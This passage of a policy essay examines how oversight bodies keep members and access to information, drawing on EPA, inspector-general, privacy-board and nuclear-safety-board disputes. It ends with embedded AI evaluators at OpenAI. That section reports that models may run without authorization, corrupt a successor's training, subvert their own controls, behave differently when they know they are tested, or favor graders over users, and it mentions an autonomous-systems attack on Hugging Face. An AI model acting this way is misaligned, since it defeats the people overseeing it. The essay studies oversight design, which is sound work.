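The argument is convincing for a body that advises only the leader, but not for one whose judgment other people rely on. Congress uses inspectors general to learn what is going on inside departments, and a leader who picks the inspector is choosing who will examine them. The law sometimes shows which kind of body it is creating. For example, Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency's clean air committee to include a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and someone from a state pollution agency. It would have little reason to specify this for an administrator's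 private advisers. By the same reasoning, the Defense Policy Board counts as the secretary's private advisers. The committee on sexual assault cases has a stronger claim to independence, because Austin's own list classes it as one the department was required to have.

Even for a leader's own advisers, the principle justifies replacing people but not leaving their seats empty. A secretary who wants different advice can appoint different advisers, but for 14 months the Defense Policy Board had no one to advise Hegseth.

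Only half of the argument applies to a company, because nobody elected the chief executive, who answers to directors and shareholders and not to the people a product might harm. A chief executive may choose advisers freely, but then shouldn't present them to the public as a check on the company.

### A balance rule: the ban on EPA grant recipients

Where the principle does not apply, the members need some legal protection. One possible source is the Federal Advisory Committee Act's requirement that membership be "fairly balanced".

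In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred anyone receiving an EPA research grant from sitting on the agency's 22 advisory committees. He exempted state, tribal and local government recipients. He said the rule would protect the committees' independence, since members who took the agency's money might be, or appear to be, unable to judge it objectively. In other settings this would be a sound rule, and people make the same complaint about AI evaluators paid by developers.

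The ban on EPA grant holders serving on the agency's advisory committees mainly affected scientists at universities and other nonprofit institutions, where most grant holders work. Scientists employed by industry remained eligible. Grant holders tend to be leaders in their fields, and the committees play no part in awarding the grants. The agency's own inspector general reported in 2013 that the EPA did not consider a grant in itself a financial conflict. The plaintiffs in one lawsuit alleged that the number of industry-affiliated scientists on the Science Advisory Board had tripled. One plaintiff, the biostatistician Elizabeth Anne Sheppard, had to withdraw from a $3 million grant for air pollution research to keep her committee seat. These details come from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit's decision in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. EPA* (2020). At that stage of the case,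 the judges had to take the plaintiffs' allegations as true.

Courts first had to decide whether they could review the claim that the rule unbalanced the committees. The advisory committee law gives nobody a right to sue, so the scientists relied on a general statute that lets courts set aside arbitrary or unlawful agency decisions. That statute excludes decisions for which the law gives judges no meaningful standard to apply, and two trial courts ruled for the EPA on this ground. The First Circuit disagreed, holding that judges can enforce at least the outer limits of "fairly balanced". It reasoned that a judge would have no trouble applying the clause if an agency announced that only people paid by a regulated business could serve.

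The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit read the clause differently in *Center for Policy Analysis v. Office U.S. Trade* (2008), a case about trade advisers. It held that courts could not review compliance with the clause. Whether the balance rule is enforceable may therefore depend on where the plaintiff lives.

The EPA lost mainly because it had explained the ban badly. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., found that the agency had never addressed its own earlier conclusion that grantees could give unbiased advice on matters unrelated to their grants, according to Justia's *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler* (2020). In a third case, a New York court struck the ban down on April 15, 2020, but did not make the EPA reopen the membership of any committee, according to The National Law Review's *Three Strikes and the EPA’s Scientist Advisory Committees Directive May Be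 Out*. By then the ban had lasted two and a half years, roughly one full round of appointments, since members usually serve for two or three years.

The balance rule held in the sense that the ban fell, but it works only against a host that puts its preference in writing. The First Circuit stressed that it was reviewing an agency-wide policy, not individual hiring decisions. If Pruitt had passed over grant recipients one at a time, the scientists would have had no directive to challenge. A written balance plan doesn't close this gap. Under the Pentagon's plan for its new science board, members are to have a "multiplicity" of backgrounds, but the balance "is not static" and the department's leaders may change the membership to suit the work they assign.

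The clause does not favor one side either. After the next administration reconstituted two EPA committees, unsuccessful candidates complained in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that the new committees were "unfairly balanced" (*Young v. U.S. EPA*, 2022). If courts repeatedly checked membership lists against a vague standard, they would end up choosing the members themselves, which is a fair reason for judges to intervene only in extreme cases.

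### A notice rule: the inspectors general

Inspectors general look for waste, fraud and misconduct inside federal departments. Congress created them in 1978, after Watergate, and required notice when a president removed one, but never limited the grounds for removal. During his first term, President Trump dismissed inspectors general without giving any reason beyond a loss of confidence, so Congress tightened the rule in 2022. The president must now give Congress 30 days' notice before a removal takes effect, along with the "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons", as quoted by Law & Crime.

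The rule depends on publicity. A president who has to name a specific fault in an inspector may find none, and members of Congress have 30 days to ask questions while the inspector is still at work.

On January 24, 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including those at all but two of the cabinet departments that have one. AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump* reports that each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". One was Robert Storch, the Defense Department's inspector general, dismissed three months before the department lost most of its advisers. Trump had given Congress neither notice nor reasons. Changing priorities could justify replacing a policy adviser, but it is hard to see how they justify replacing an official who looks for fraud, since that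 job is presumably the same under any administration.

Eight of the inspectors sued. Judge Ana Reyes ruled that September that the president had broken the law, which she called "obvious", Spector reported. But she refused to reinstate them. Even if the notice rule is constitutional, she wrote, the plaintiffs' "inability to perform their duties for 30 days is not irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). The president could have followed the rule and still removed them a month later, so the violation deprived them of only a month in office. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* still listed the case as ongoing in August 2026, and the inspectors are also seeking back pay.

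The reasoning is hard to fault on its own terms, but it leaves the rule with almost no force against a president willing to break it. It is based on the harm to the inspectors, whereas Congress meant to protect the people who would have read the reasons for the removal. A stronger clause would make notice a condition of removal, so that a dismissal without it has no effect and the inspector keeps the office, staff and access to records until the 30 days have run. A company could already put such a clause in an agreement with an outside assessor. For officials whom the president appoints, the clause might not survive the Supreme Court's recent shift on presidential removal power.

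### Removal protection: the privacy board

Removal protection, a rule that members may be dismissed only for stated causes or by a stated procedure, is meant to give stronger protection than notice. Congress left it to be inferred for the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which checks whether the government follows its own safeguards when it conducts surveillance. The president nominates members of both parties to the board's five seats for six-year terms, subject to the Senate's consent, but the statute does not expressly say when a president may remove them.

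On January 21, 2025, the White House emailed the board's Democratic members Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten asking them to resign within two days, and dismissed them when they refused, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). Just Security's *“Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board* reports that three Democrats were dismissed, all on January 22, which seems inconsistent with a two-day deadline. The third was the chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, who was already about to leave.

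One Republican member remained, so the board had no quorum. It could neither open nor close a project, though its staff could continue work that the members had already approved, according to The Record. The board still had its office, staff and website, but it could not reach any new findings. Vacancies can also leave a board without a quorum even when no one is dismissed, a danger the nuclear safety board has faced.

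In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ordered the two members reinstated. According to Nonprofit Issues' *DC Court voids termination of directors*, he reasoned that the board's "structure and function" showed that Congress had meant to restrict removal, even though the statute doesn't say so. A board meant to check the executive branch would make little sense if the president could remove all its members at will. The Justice Department replied on appeal that the statute contains no clear protection against removal, and that Congress was unlikely to have created one without saying so when it rewrote the law in 2007, according to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025). Both arguments are reasonable, which is a good reason to state removal protection explicitly in the statute.

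Walton's order stood for less than six weeks. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit suspended it on July 1 (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). In October the court put the whole appeal on hold to wait for the Supreme Court (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025).

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld Trump's dismissal of Federal Trade Commission member Rebecca Slaughter by six votes to three, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The commission's statute expressly allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office". Trump had alleged none of these, saying instead that Slaughter's service was inconsistent with his administration's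 priorities. The justices also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent on which such protections had rested. In a separate ruling, they did not let Trump remove a Federal Reserve governor, the National Constitution Center notes.

The ruling does not clearly settle the privacy board's case. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* concludes that it probably reaches commissions that wield executive power, for example by suing in federal court, issuing binding regulations or deciding claims. The privacy board mostly reviews and advises, so its members could argue that they exercise no executive power of the kind the justices meant. They would still have to persuade a court that the statute protects them. If the argument about executive power succeeds, members of a US federal oversight body could be safe from dismissal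 only while the body cannot compel anyone, and each step from advising toward blocking would put their jobs at greater risk.

Hosts outside the federal government do not face this limit. A university, company or foreign ministry can promise in its charter to dismiss members only for stated causes, and the *Slaughter* ruling does not affect whether that promise is binding.

The speed of events matters as much as the law, because the board lost its quorum within days, while the litigation over it ran for more than a year. A designer can reduce this problem without resolving the dispute over removal, by letting members stay on until a successor takes the seat, or by giving someone else the power of appointment when a seat has been empty for, say, ninety days. Lowering the quorum is riskier, since it would have let the one remaining member issue findings in the name of a board that Congress had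 designed to include members of two parties. A holdover rule may also leave the host with a poor member for as long as the Senate delays confirming a successor.

### Google's AI council

In all these cases the host's leaders removed the members, or tried to. Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council is harder to classify because the pressure came from the host's own staff. Google announced the council on March 26, 2019, with eight outside members who were to meet four times that year and advise on the ethics of its AI work. One was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a letter demanding her removal over her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on April 4, before its first meeting, saying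 it "can't function as we wanted".

The employees had a serious point, because a company that seats someone on an ethics council vouches for that person's judgment on ethics, and some of the signers belonged to the groups in question. The other side had a serious point too. Google's products reach people of all political views, and a council on which no prominent conservative could sit would have struggled to meet anything like the federal requirement for balanced viewpoints. Federal law doesn't help much in choosing between these arguments, since "fairly balanced" doesn't specify which views a committee needs.

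Google's staff showed that a host's employees can bring down an oversight body as surely as its chief executive can. Protecting members from removal by management would not have prevented this. Google did not neutralize the council, however, because it abolished it publicly and gave a reason, and the staff did not silence a finding, because the council had made none.

Google had no way to settle a dispute about one member without ending the appointments of all eight. Austin had faced a similar problem and dismissed hundreds of people to remove about thirty. A host can avoid this by publishing its selection criteria and proposed names a few weeks before it appoints anyone, and by having someone other than its own management rule on objections to each candidate. Some candidates would refuse to go through a public review. Google might still have had the same dispute, in March instead of April,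 but it would have been over one nomination, with the other seven members ready to start work.

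## Getting information from a government host

An oversight body whose members keep their seats still has to find out what its host is doing. Inside a government, its ability to do so depends on its access rule, which is the law, order or contract that says which records, places and people it may reach. Congress gave a strong access rule to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), which oversees the Department of Energy (DOE) and decides for itself what it needs to see. DOE has narrowed that rule twice. Congress reversed the first change, which began in 2018. The second began in early 2026 and was still under way that November.

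### The board and its powers

During the Cold War, the government kept independent overseers away from weapons production, and workers, neighbors and the environment suffered serious harm, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026). Congress created the Safety Board in 1988, after revelations of reckless operations. The board is part of the executive branch but sits outside the Department of Energy (DOE), and the president appoints its five members. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *DOE and the Safety Board Should Collaborate to Develop a Written Agreement* (2020) that the board had about 90 staff to cover more than 150 facilities at ten sites. Ten of the staff were resident inspectors, who watched daily operations at five sites and reported every week.

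The board can investigate, hold public hearings and issue subpoenas (DNFSB, 2026), but it cannot set rules for a plant or fine anyone. It can also set reporting requirements that bind the energy secretary, and make formal recommendations. The secretary must accept or reject each recommendation, in whole or in part, publish the decision with reasons in the Federal Register, and send it to Congress. If the secretary accepts, the department must also write a plan to carry out the recommendation.

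*Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access to Nuke Weapons Sites* (Leone, 2018) reports that by August 2018 the board had made just under 60 recommendations and the department had yet to reply to four. The board can still act after the department rejects a recommendation. When the department turned down a 2019 recommendation on tritium facilities at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, the board required a yearly report and briefing on safety improvements there.

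In 2018 the statute required the secretary to give the board "ready access" to the facilities, personnel and information "the Board considers necessary". The secretary could refuse only a person who lacked a security clearance or didn't need the access for their duties. The department applied these rules day to day through a manual first written with the board in 1996.

On May 14, 2018, the department replaced the manual with Order 140.1. The board's chairman had received a draft 18 days earlier and suggested changes. The department accepted some of them, but not the ones about which buildings and people the board could protect.

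### Workers and lower-hazard buildings

The order defined "public health and safety" as the health and safety of people beyond a site's boundaries, which excluded everyone who worked there. The statute did not define "public", but the board had included workers since its first annual report in 1991, and the department routinely discussed the board's worker-safety role in its reports to Congress until 2015. GAO counted at least seven recommendations on worker safety since 1990, all of which the department accepted without questioning the board's authority. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that opposed the order, counted at least 13 in its *Public Comment on Nuclear Safety Board's Access to Information*, and counted 21 of the board's 41 technical reports as addressing worker safety.

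At a public hearing in August 2018, Matthew Moury, an associate under secretary of energy, confirmed that the board could no longer make formal recommendations about protecting workers. He said the department would still welcome such concerns in another form. However, the secretary has to respond only to formal recommendations, so the board could publish a finding that workers were in danger and nobody would have to answer it. "Our effectiveness is only as good as the department response to our advice," board member Joyce Connery said at the hearing. She also argued that a release off the site can start with small failures that hurt only workers, so the board could not judge the public's safety without examining those failures.

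A second clause in Order 140.1 removed nuclear facilities rated Category 3 or below from the board's oversight. The department grades facilities by how far an accident could cause significant harm, with Category 1 reaching beyond the site, Category 2 across the site, and Category 3 only close by. Officials told GAO that accidents in the exempted facilities could hurt only workers on the site, whom the board had no authority to protect. The exemption therefore depended on the new definition of the public.

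The board's technical director, Chris Roscetti, estimated that the order could cut the number of weapons facilities open to the board by about 70%, but Connery expected the department to limit its responses more than the board's access. One exempt building was a laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that the department needed to make new plutonium cores for warheads. That same month the department affirmed a plan to raise the laboratory's limit on plutonium-equivalent material from just under 40 grams to 400, Leone reported.

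The order did let the board see the information behind a low rating if it asked. That was a useful check, but the department still graded the buildings and decided which grades of building the board could oversee. DNFSB's *Board Concerns with DOE Order 140.1* objected to a related exemption for activities that could not affect public health and safety. The department would have decided which activities those were, although the law gave that judgment to the board.

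### Draft papers and closed meetings

The order also let officials withhold drafts and other "predecisional" papers and keep the board's staff out of deliberative meetings. It repeated the promise of ready access but dropped the words "as the Board considers necessary", so the department would decide what the board needed. GAO found no basis in the statute for either change.

The clearest loss of access was at the Pantex Plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons. Study groups there look for weaknesses in the procedures, equipment and training for handling nuclear explosives, then deliberate before writing a report. The board's staff had observed these deliberations since at least 1993. In May 2018 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the semi-autonomous part of the department that runs the weapons program, emailed the staff that they could no longer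 attend. The board's chairman later dated the exclusion to March. If that date is right, officials excluded the staff first and used the order to justify it afterwards.

In April 2019, Connery told a public meeting that DOE had kept DNFSB staff out of "certain meetings" twice in a row, and called the refusal a "140 roadblock" (Leone, 2019, *DNFSB Locked Out of Meetings at Nuke Sites After DOE Order*). Connery did not name the site, so it may not have been Pantex. In April 2020, NNSA let the board's staff back into the Pantex deliberations on a trial basis, only as observers.

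An observer at such a meeting can hear which doubts the experts raised and why they dropped them, details that a final report may leave out. Drafts matter because Congress had asked the board to comment early in the design of new facilities, when changes are still cheap. Roscetti gave the more urgent example of an emergency, when information moves quickly and nobody has fully checked it, so officials could call nearly all of it predecisional.

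### Contractors and the liaison

Private contractors run the weapons sites and employ most of the people there. According to DNFSB's *Staff Assessment of Major Changes from DOE Manual 140.1-1B to Order 140.1*, the new order required contractors to refer every request from the board to a department liaison and to respond only when the liaison formally told them to. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that by August the board's staff were having trouble getting information about a worker's complaint at Los Alamos and documents on safety problems at its plutonium facility. Contractors at three sites told GAO they no longer knew whether they could talk to the board's staff without a department official in the room.

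GAO's figures from Savannah River show how much the board's access to information depended on local managers. Two department offices there worked under the same order. The cleanup office, which handled the vast majority of about 3,700 requests between January 2017 and July 2020, let contractors answer the board directly as long as they kept the office informed. The NNSA office had only about 550 requests, but five senior managers had to review every document before it left the site, and the office's median response time rose markedly. At Los Alamos, NNSA let its contractors answer directly, while the cleanup office sent everything through a single reviewer.

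The order's wording therefore can't explain all of the delay. Some cautious managers took it as a reason to add approvals. Senior officials said they had been unaware of any significant delays, but the board's staff said they had reported the delays. At the Hanford site in Washington State, one contractor was still following the old manual in January 2020 because the new order wasn't yet in its contract.

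When an office was slow to provide information, the board could write to the secretary. It did so in January 2020 about five overdue requests at Los Alamos, and in May about ten at Savannah River. The offices soon supplied most of the Los Alamos information and all of the Savannah River information.

### The department's defence

Dan Brouillette, then deputy secretary of energy, told the August hearing that the order did not hinder cooperation with the board or prevent it from giving independent advice. He left without taking questions. The department mainly argued that it is accountable for its plants because it owns and regulates them, whereas the board only advises. In its view, the old manual had blurred that distinction, and the order only gave instructions to the department's own personnel.

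There was evidence for the blurring. According to the manual, the board could accept or reject the department's plans for carrying out recommendations, but the statute does not give it that authority. A commission on the national laboratories found in 2015 that staff sometimes mistook remarks in the board's updates for formal recommendations and followed them. In 2017 the laboratories' directors complained that the department had let the board become a regulator in practice, even of work unrelated to weapons.

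The department had a real problem, because when staff treat an adviser's every remark as a rule, the adviser is running the plant without being responsible for it. But the department could have told its staff that they were free to disagree with the board. Withholding records from an adviser doesn't clarify who is in charge. The laboratory directors had made a narrower request, that the department stop applying the board's recommendations to facilities outside the board's remit.

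Officials also had a reason to keep drafts and deliberations private, because people may be slower to raise tentative doubts when an outsider is listening. When NNSA readmitted the board's staff at Pantex, it still reserved the right to close some sessions to everyone outside the study group.

The case for leaving out workers was weaker. The department's lawyers drafted an opinion based on another definition in the Atomic Energy Act and on the history of the board's statute, but never finished it. GAO noted that the draft did not explain why the department had changed its position.

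Saving money was a stated aim of the change, and Moury said formal recommendations cost more to answer than informal concerns. But keeping the board at a distance also cost money. In February 2019 the board recommended safety improvements at Pantex. NNSA accepted the recommendation but wrote its plan without consulting the board's staff, a step the old manual called for. The board judged the plan inadequate, repeated the recommendation and held a public meeting that December. The department then agreed to start again. An NNSA official at Pantex told GAO that involving the staff earlier would have reduced rework.

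POGO suspected that contractors were behind the order, because they had asked the department to revise the manual and found the board's requests burdensome. The contractors did have influence, since the directors' complaint helped shape the department's review. But they weren't the only cause, because the department had been trying to replace the manual since 2006.

### How Congress repaired the rule

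Within two days of the first hearing, New Mexico's two senators sought to suspend the order through a spending bill. The board held a second hearing in November 2018, and its chairman told Congress the following April that the members unanimously believed the order violated the law. The department declined to suspend it. A December 2019 defense law succeeded by rewriting the board's statute to explicitly rule out most of the order's restrictions.

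One of them partly survived. DOE's *Desk Reference*, a guide to the replacement order, still has contractors coordinate the board's formal requests with the site liaison.

| Subject | Order 140.1, May 2018 | Rules after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what the board needs | The department, by omission | The board, with "prompt and unfettered access" |
| Workers | Outside "public health and safety" | Expressly part of the board's mission |
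| Lower-hazard buildings | Exempt | Open to the board whatever their category |
| Drafts and deliberations | Officials could withhold them | Open to the board, which may not publish protected material |
| Grounds for refusal | Several, including privacy law | Only a lack of clearance, or no need for access in the person's duties |
| Contractors | Respond only when the liaison says so | Coordinate formal requests with the liaison |

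The law also required the board and the secretary to report refusals to Congress twice a year, and the secretary had to give the reason for each.

The department issued Order 140.1A on June 15, 2020, when the original order had been in force for 25 months. Congress had directed the department to work with the board on the board's specific concerns, but the department wrote the revision alone and then sent the board a draft. The board's chairman replied that the text would settle the legal objections.

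In October 2020 GAO reported that the new order matched the statute, but that a disagreement remained over the secretary's power to refuse access to anyone who does not need it for their duties. The board understood this to mean particular individuals, such as an engineer with no role in the review at hand. Some of the department's lawyers suggested that it allowed broader refusals, without saying how much broader. GAO recommended a written agreement to settle the point, and both sides accepted. The department rejected a further recommendation to train its staff better on the order, saying that existing training was adequate.

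In 2021, Congress ordered the two agencies to write the agreement. They signed it in February 2022 and added a supplement that June. The agreement confirmed the board's access to routine meetings and site databases. The arrangement seemed to be working as late as July 1, 2025, when the board told Congress it had no refusals to report from the previous six months (DNFSB, 2025).

### The refusals of 2026

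The board had already lost its quorum when its acting chairman, Thomas Summers, left on October 18, 2025. Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027, was then the only member, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). The Arms Control Association said that by November 2026 the White House had still not nominated enough members to fill the board. A campaign text in nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026) blames recent administrations of both parties for the empty seats.

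Without a quorum, the board can't issue formal recommendations, so the secretary has no new ones to accept or reject. The Energy Department benefits from the lack of a quorum but didn't cause it, since the president appoints the board's members.

Access began to shrink that same October, when NNSA sites began leaving requests unanswered. In January 2026 NNSA confirmed that it had dropped the board's staff from a regular safety call with its sites, and it stopped sending them reports from its Nevada office. In February it cut off their access to databases at the Nevada site. On March 10, two senior department officials issued a memorandum on dealing with the board. According to an April 29 letter from DNFSB (2026), the department claims in the memorandum the right to refuse access if it decides, without the board, that the board lacks jurisdiction. As at Pantex in 2018, some refusals came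 before the document that justified them.

The board's staff met the Nevada office's general counsel on April 16 to discuss the trend, according to DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026). In the letter two weeks later, the board asked Secretary Chris Wright to grant the requests or formally refuse them, and to reply within 30 days. Wright did not respond. On July 10 DNFSB (2026) told Congress about eight explicit refusals and called its access problems the most significant in its history.

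Several refusals relied on grounds that Congress had ruled out in 2019. In March NNSA stopped sending the board weekly reports from its Y-12 weapons complex because they contained "deliberative or pre-decisional" information. In June it withheld the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules at Pantex, saying they were "intended strictly for internal purposes". The same day, it barred the board's staff from planning meetings for subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.

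The most serious case concerned the electrical testers that Pantex workers use on nuclear explosives. A tester that sends stray current into a weapon could be very dangerous, and the testers also confirm that some of the weapon's safety components work. The staff had asked for 33 documents and held two meetings about them. On March 11, the day after the memorandum, NNSA paused its cooperation while it considered whether the review was within the board's jurisdiction. In July the board told Congress that it had been unable to carry out the review. The testers may be safe, but the board could not have found them unsafe, so by the test used in these cases the department had neutralized it on that question.

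All this comes from the board, which is a party to the dispute, though its account gives dates and quotes the refusals. The board also acknowledged some cooperation. NNSA sent slides from the safety call and resumed the Nevada reports with parts blacked out, and the April letter mentions "recent productive engagements".

The department's argument about jurisdiction also has some basis. The statute covers only defense nuclear facilities, and weapons sites contain other buildings too. NNSA said one set of closed planning meetings dealt largely with facilities outside that definition. But the board cannot tell whether a redacted line concerns a facility it oversees, and it said the redactions hid information it needed to judge facilities clearly within its remit.

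Some career officials said instead that they had not responded because the board had no quorum. The law grants access to what "the Board" considers necessary, which raises a fair question about whether one member counts as the board. In its April letter, DNFSB replied that the department's duty to cooperate does not depend on a quorum, and that some powers had already been delegated to the chairperson and the staff. That answer seems right for ordinary requests, because otherwise a president could end the board's access to records by leaving seats empty.

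The department made its decisions while the board's requests were still pending. The board had asked for a list, by December 18, 2025, of the regulations that might receive expiry dates. It never received one, and in May 2026 the department issued a rule adding expiry provisions to several regulations. On August 13 the department announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 directives and cancelled four. The department says this modernizes its operations by replacing procedural compliance with accountability for results. A month earlier, the board had complained that it could not see large numbers of draft safety directives, some of which were probably in the package. In a November 20 letter, legislators asked the department's acting inspector general to investigate how the department had chosen the changes and how much influence contractors had (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

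Three days later, the board still lacked full access to the Nevada site, according to *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026).

### Which access clauses held

The twice-yearly report to Congress has held up best. It needs nothing from the host, and Lee could send it as the only member left. It also turned a series of unanswered emails into a dated public list. But it covers requests that the secretary "denied", and officials can avoid denying a request by not replying. In January 2026 the board had to tell Congress that there had been no formal refusals, only delays. By July it was listing long-overdue requests as "constructive denials", a category of its own. A better clause would treat silence as refusal after a fixed period. The department's guide already has a nonbinding guideline of 15 working days for ordinary documents and 20 for classified ones.

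The department's 2018 order was easy to fault because it obviously left out the words "as the Board considers necessary," which remained in the statute. Those words have helped less against the claim about jurisdiction, which concerns what the board is responsible for, not what it needs. A drafter can separate the two questions by letting the body read any record from a site it oversees while limiting its findings to matters within its mandate. The host would lose some privacy about unrelated work, and it could no longer decide alone what falls within the mandate. The clause should also name who can exercise the right to read records when the body has no quorum.

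The few permitted grounds for refusal are clear, but officials well below the secretary refused requests on other grounds. The limits would be harder to ignore if a refusal were valid only when the secretary signed it and cited a permitted ground. This need not take much of the secretary's time, because only refusals would need a signature. Supplying documents would not, and the department said it had supplied more than 4,000 in the two years after the 2018 order.

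Letting the board read drafts but not publish them addresses most of the concern about candor, and it is a good arrangement for a host acting in good faith. NNSA still went back to withholding them. The 2022 agreement gave staff at both agencies a common procedure, but nobody outside the agencies had to enforce it, and the department stopped following parts of it. A contract with an AI company raises a similar enforcement problem.

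Only Congress made the department change its rules. GAO could identify the problem and recommend a remedy, and the board's hearings supplied evidence, but neither could force the department to change. The board has the legal power to issue subpoenas, but it is unclear whether one member could use it, or who would enforce a subpoena against a department in the same executive branch. Congress took 19 months to act the first time, when the board still had enough members to hold hearings and speak unanimously. In 2026, Congress had a detailed list of refusals by July, and the restrictions in Nevada were still in place more than four months later.

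## Getting information inside an AI company

The nuclear safety board can cite a statute when officials refuse it a record, but evaluators who work inside an AI company have only an agreement with that company. By mid-September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. The agreements OpenAI announced in November gave them considerably less, and by early December one evaluator had complained publicly that OpenAI had narrowed the evaluator's work further.

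### Why evaluators asked to work inside

Until recently, AI companies often gave outside evaluators only a model's final checkpoint, the saved copy from the end of its training, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is not enough, because some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. A model with aims its developers did not intend might, for example, start running without authorization inside the company or corrupt the training of its successor. Evaluators also cannot examine a company's procedures, such as how staff respond to worrying behavior, by sending prompts to a model. In addition, models may recognize when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that, in Apollo's earlier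 research with OpenAI, this awareness affected how models behaved.

An attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, brought these arguments to a wider public. Details of the attack shook the field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo argues that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

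Charnock and colleagues describe employee-like access as access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documentation. Evaluators want to examine models at several points during training because comparing checkpoints can show when a behavior appeared, which they can't tell from the finished model alone. Apollo and OpenAI found, for example, that as reinforcement learning (training by reward) progresses, models can increasingly favor what a grader prefers over what users ask for.

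Evaluators also want records such as training data, test results and transcripts of what models did. Internal messages can show what staff were worried about before anyone wrote a formal document. Staff can also tell an outsider which of many transcripts are worth reading. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "tell you what you're missing".

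### Publication terms before the pledges

Evaluators had already worked with OpenAI for several years, under contracts that required the company's written approval before they published anything. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of these contracts. Evaluators had to keep unreleased models, those models' outputs and any work they produced with them confidential. The contract terms were also confidential, so evaluators could not tell readers what they had agreed to leave out unless OpenAI allowed it.

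OpenAI said that it reviewed drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It pointed to several reports published after review, including one on GPT-5 by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one by Apollo on an earlier model. Those reports show that OpenAI allowed some findings to be published, but not whether it blocked others. The publication clause doesn't limit the reasons for which OpenAI could block them.

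METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a narrower kind of approval. The participating companies gave METR their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works), and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. When a company approves only the disclosure of particular facts, rather than the whole publication, the evaluator can still state a conclusion the company dislikes, but may have to do so without its best evidence.

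### The pledges and the November agreements

According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic was the first to pledge independent embedded evaluators with employee-level access. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge, promising "employee-like access".

Ten days later OpenAI published a document on what it wanted from outside assessors. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with external safety experts, wrote that access should let them "reach their own conclusions about the effectiveness of our safeguards". *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the document is built around safety cases, which are structured arguments that a company is managing the risks of some activity adequately. Each safety case must state its assumptions and any remaining risk. Assessors would check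 whether the evidence holds up and whether the team kept to the conditions. OpenAI expected several assessors to take different parts suited to their expertise. It also wanted time to fix problems before publication and the right to request redactions.

The document therefore described a different role from the one in Altman's pledge. An employee with wide access may notice something nobody thought to ask about, whereas an assessor testing one part of a safety case starts from a claim the company wrote.

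On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four groups:

- Apollo Research would send six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. It would assess four claims in two stages: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.
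- METR would look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Within that run and the agreed access, METR could set its own priorities. The two also had a preliminary agreement on a second assessment.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, would spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests that OpenAI itself uses to detect deception and similar behavior.
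- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, would help monitor and debug training runs.

Goodfire differs from the others because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right given the definition of an embedded oversight body. Goodfire may make OpenAI's models safer, but its main task is to help OpenAI rather than to check it for anyone else. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

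OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling commitments under an agreement called the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but notes that the company did not mention Altman's pledge. He welcomes the program because nobody forced OpenAI to start it and the partners are credible, but concludes that it does not deliver what Altman promised. Transluce had conceded this three days before OpenAI's announcement. It wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff would see information that outside evaluators had generally not seen before, but that their access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

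### The promise and the terms compared

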